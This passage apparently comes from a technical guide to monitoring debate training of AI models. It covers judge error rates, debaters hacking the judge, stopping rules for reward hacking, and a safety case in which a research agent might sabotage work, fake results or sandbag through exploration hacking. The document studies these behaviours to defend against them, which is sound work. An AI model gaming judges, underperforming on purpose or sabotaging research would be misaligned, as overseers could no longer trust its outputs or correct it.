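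(63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) ≈ 0.61.

The table compares this with two ways the run might go if the proposer's accuracy stays at 70%.

| The judge accepts | Proposer's score | Critic's score | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 right, 9 wrong | 0.72 | 0.28 | 84% | 0.61 |
| 69 right, 26 wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 73% | 0.25 |
| 20 right, 2 wrong | 0.22 | 0.78 | 48% | 0.24 |

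In the second row, the proposer is hacking the judge. Its score has risen from 0.72 to 0.95 because the judge now accepts almost everything, but it is no more accurate than before. In the third row, the critic is hacking the judge, which now rejects 50 of the 70 right answers. Someone who saw only the scores might think that the proposer had become much better in the second row, and that in the third it had become worse or the critic had become better at finding real errors. The MCC is almost the same in both rows, so a designer needs the two error rates to tell which debater is responsible.

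The MCC can also fall when nobody is hacking. If the judge keeps accepting 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but the proposer improves until 95 of its 100 answers are right, the MCC drops from 0.61 to 0.39. Kenton and colleagues chose the MCC partly because an uneven mix of right and wrong answers affects it less than it affects accuracy, but it still has some effect. One remedy is to recalculate the MCC as if the share of right answers had stayed at its starting level.

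A hundred answers are too few for this kind of monitoring. If 30 of them are wrong and the judge accepts 9 of those, its true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be from 17% to 48%. With 300 wrong answers and the same acceptance rate, the range narrows to about 25–35%.

### Matches between earlier and later versions

To see whether the debaters are still learning, a designer can match saved copies from different stages of training, as Kenton and colleagues did. This invented example shows the proposer's share of the votes:

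| | Proposer at step 100 | Proposer at step 200 | Proposer at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at step 100 | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Critic at step 200 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Critic at step 300 | 33% | 41% | 50% |

During training, each proposer meets only the critic from the same step, so the designer sees 50% every time. But the figures rise from left to right across each row and fall from top to bottom down each column, which means the proposer is improving against any fixed critic and the critic is improving too. If every figure were close to 50%, both would have stopped learning.

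The matches can also reveal debaters cycling through the same strategies. For example, a critic might beat the latest proposer with an objection that earlier proposers could answer. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of this, but they only matched versions that were at most 5% of the training run apart. Adding a few much older opponents would make a slow cycle easier to detect.

The same judge casts all the votes, so debaters may improve only by getting better at tricking that judge. The designer should use the answer key to split the results by whether the proposer was right. If later critics win more debates against right answers as well as wrong ones, they are learning to mislead the judge.

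### Warning signs in the transcripts

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's reasoning gets shorter | It repeats the proposer's steps instead of checking them | Insert an error into a solution and see whether the judge notices |
| Speeches get longer or more emphatic | The judge favours length or confidence | Rewrite them briefly and plainly, then judge them again |
| The proposer comments on the verdict or the judge | It is writing the judge's conclusion in advance | Delete the comments and judge again |
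| The critic never concedes | Conceding earns it nothing | Count its attacks on right answers and how many succeed |
| False rejections rise | The critic's false objections have become more convincing | Judge the same answers without the critique |

None of these signs proves that a run has gone wrong. In the DeepMind experiments, critics almost stopped conceding even in runs where the proposer's accuracy held steady. The weakened judge's responses became shorter in every format, including the one with the best verdicts. The signs are most useful for deciding which transcripts to examine first.

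### Stopping rules and later audits

The designer should write down the stopping rules before the full run, because a rising score makes it tempting to explain away bad results later. Lyu and colleagues counted a trick as exploited when the share of evaluation answers using it had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. Requiring two checks prevents many false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 checks is 79%, but the chance of two in a row is only about 7%.

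An AI monitor that reads transcripts also needs a threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets it so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the harmless examples in a held-out set.

For a debate, a reasonable rule would be to pause the run if either of the judge's error rates rises by ten percentage points at two checks in a row. The designer should then return to a copy saved before the first alarm and change the format. The set of known answers must be large enough that chance alone is unlikely to cause such a rise.

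Blocking the particular trick and continuing training is unlikely to be enough. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the model's first trick blocked, and the model began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

Audits should continue on questions the designer has not used to choose between versions, much as Koretz and colleagues gave schoolchildren a test that nobody was preparing them for. If the developer uses the proposer without a critic after training, the audits should cover the proposer's real work, which may differ from the training tasks.

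### Testing without known answers

On a task such as planning research, the designer can't calculate an MCC or see when accuracy has peaked, so a format whose accuracy stays level is safer than one with a slightly higher peak. The designer can look for such a format on related tasks with known answers.

Another partial test is whether the judge catches inserted errors. Experts could approve a set of research plans, and the designer could make a flawed copy of each, for example by removing the control group. If the judge accepts the flawed copies nearly as often as the originals, the format isn't ready. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because real mistakes are often subtler and a trained proposer may make the mistakes that the judge overlooks.

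Some answers also become known later. A debate about how an experiment will turn out can be scored once the experiment has been run, which gives a slow but reliable audit.

Human reviewers are a weaker substitute for an answer key. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people read a model's answers and then did their own research online. They became more confident in the answers even when those were wrong. Reviewers should therefore record their own view before they see the proposal, and the designer shouldn't treat their confidence as evidence.

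### What success on mathematics or code implies

Gould and colleagues argue that if debate training can't improve accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, it almost certainly won't on less clear-cut ones. That is plausible when debate failed because the judge didn't follow valid objections or the critic overwhelmed the judge with false ones. It is less convincing when the task left little room for debate to help, as on the Lean proofs, where more thinking worked better.

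Success carries over less reliably from one domain to another. The rebuttal helped on programming problems but hurt on proofs, although a computer can check both. In programming, the critic can also offer unusually strong evidence, a specific input on which the program fails. On one of the ten programming problems, even the best critics couldn't find such an input, and selecting for stronger critiques lowered accuracy. Critics of a research plan are often in a similar position, because they may have good reasons for doubt but no conclusive proof.

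If a format passes on mathematics or code, that therefore justifies testing it on the next task, but not relying on it there. The designer should move in small steps, for example from code with complete tests to code with partial tests, and then to experimental designs whose results will be known later.

### What a debate safety case would require

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training for safety. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this sketch, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the data centre.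 The company uses the paper only if it passes several debates about whether it is true.

| Claim | Main evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Neither debater could earn much more by playing differently | The agent may avoid trying certain strategies |
| Playing well means giving right answers | A proof about the game and tests of the judges | Judges may share the same biases |
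| The agent stays honest in use | Continued debate and training on its real work | The agent may do serious harm before the next update |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Small errors may add up across sessions |

The first claim is the furthest from having good evidence. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could protect a bad habit by never trying the better alternative. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Scores that have stopped rising don't rule it out. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer and training the critic further to see whether the proposer's reward drops, but they say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee. In tests by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, weaker judges and longer debates slowed the removal of deliberate underperformance through training.

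For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since offered a simpler game with a stronger guarantee, based on strategies that are best whatever the opponent does. Both games cover problems whose answers stay the same despite small doubts, and Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that most research questions are of this kind. Training is another obstacle, since the debaters learned very little when Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate.

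The tests described above mostly support one part of this second claim, that judges don't make too many systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry more about mistakes that judges make consistently. Trial debates with known answers can measure these consistent mistakes in mathematics, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other fields.

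The fourth claim limits where a developer could use the argument. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions between resets and errs in about five of them (1%). Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses every error to do as much harm as possible. If successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, five are probably tolerable, but if it takes two, the argument fails. They therefore restrict the argument to settings where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster, and even there they call it "not strong with current techniques".

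*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. It argues that these cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it, and pay too little attention to reducing hazards throughout its life. Buhl and colleagues do plan for continued training and monitoring in use, but their argument starts from a debate format already chosen. Under the established practice, a developer would begin listing possible harms while still choosing the judge and the rules, and would revise the list after every audit.
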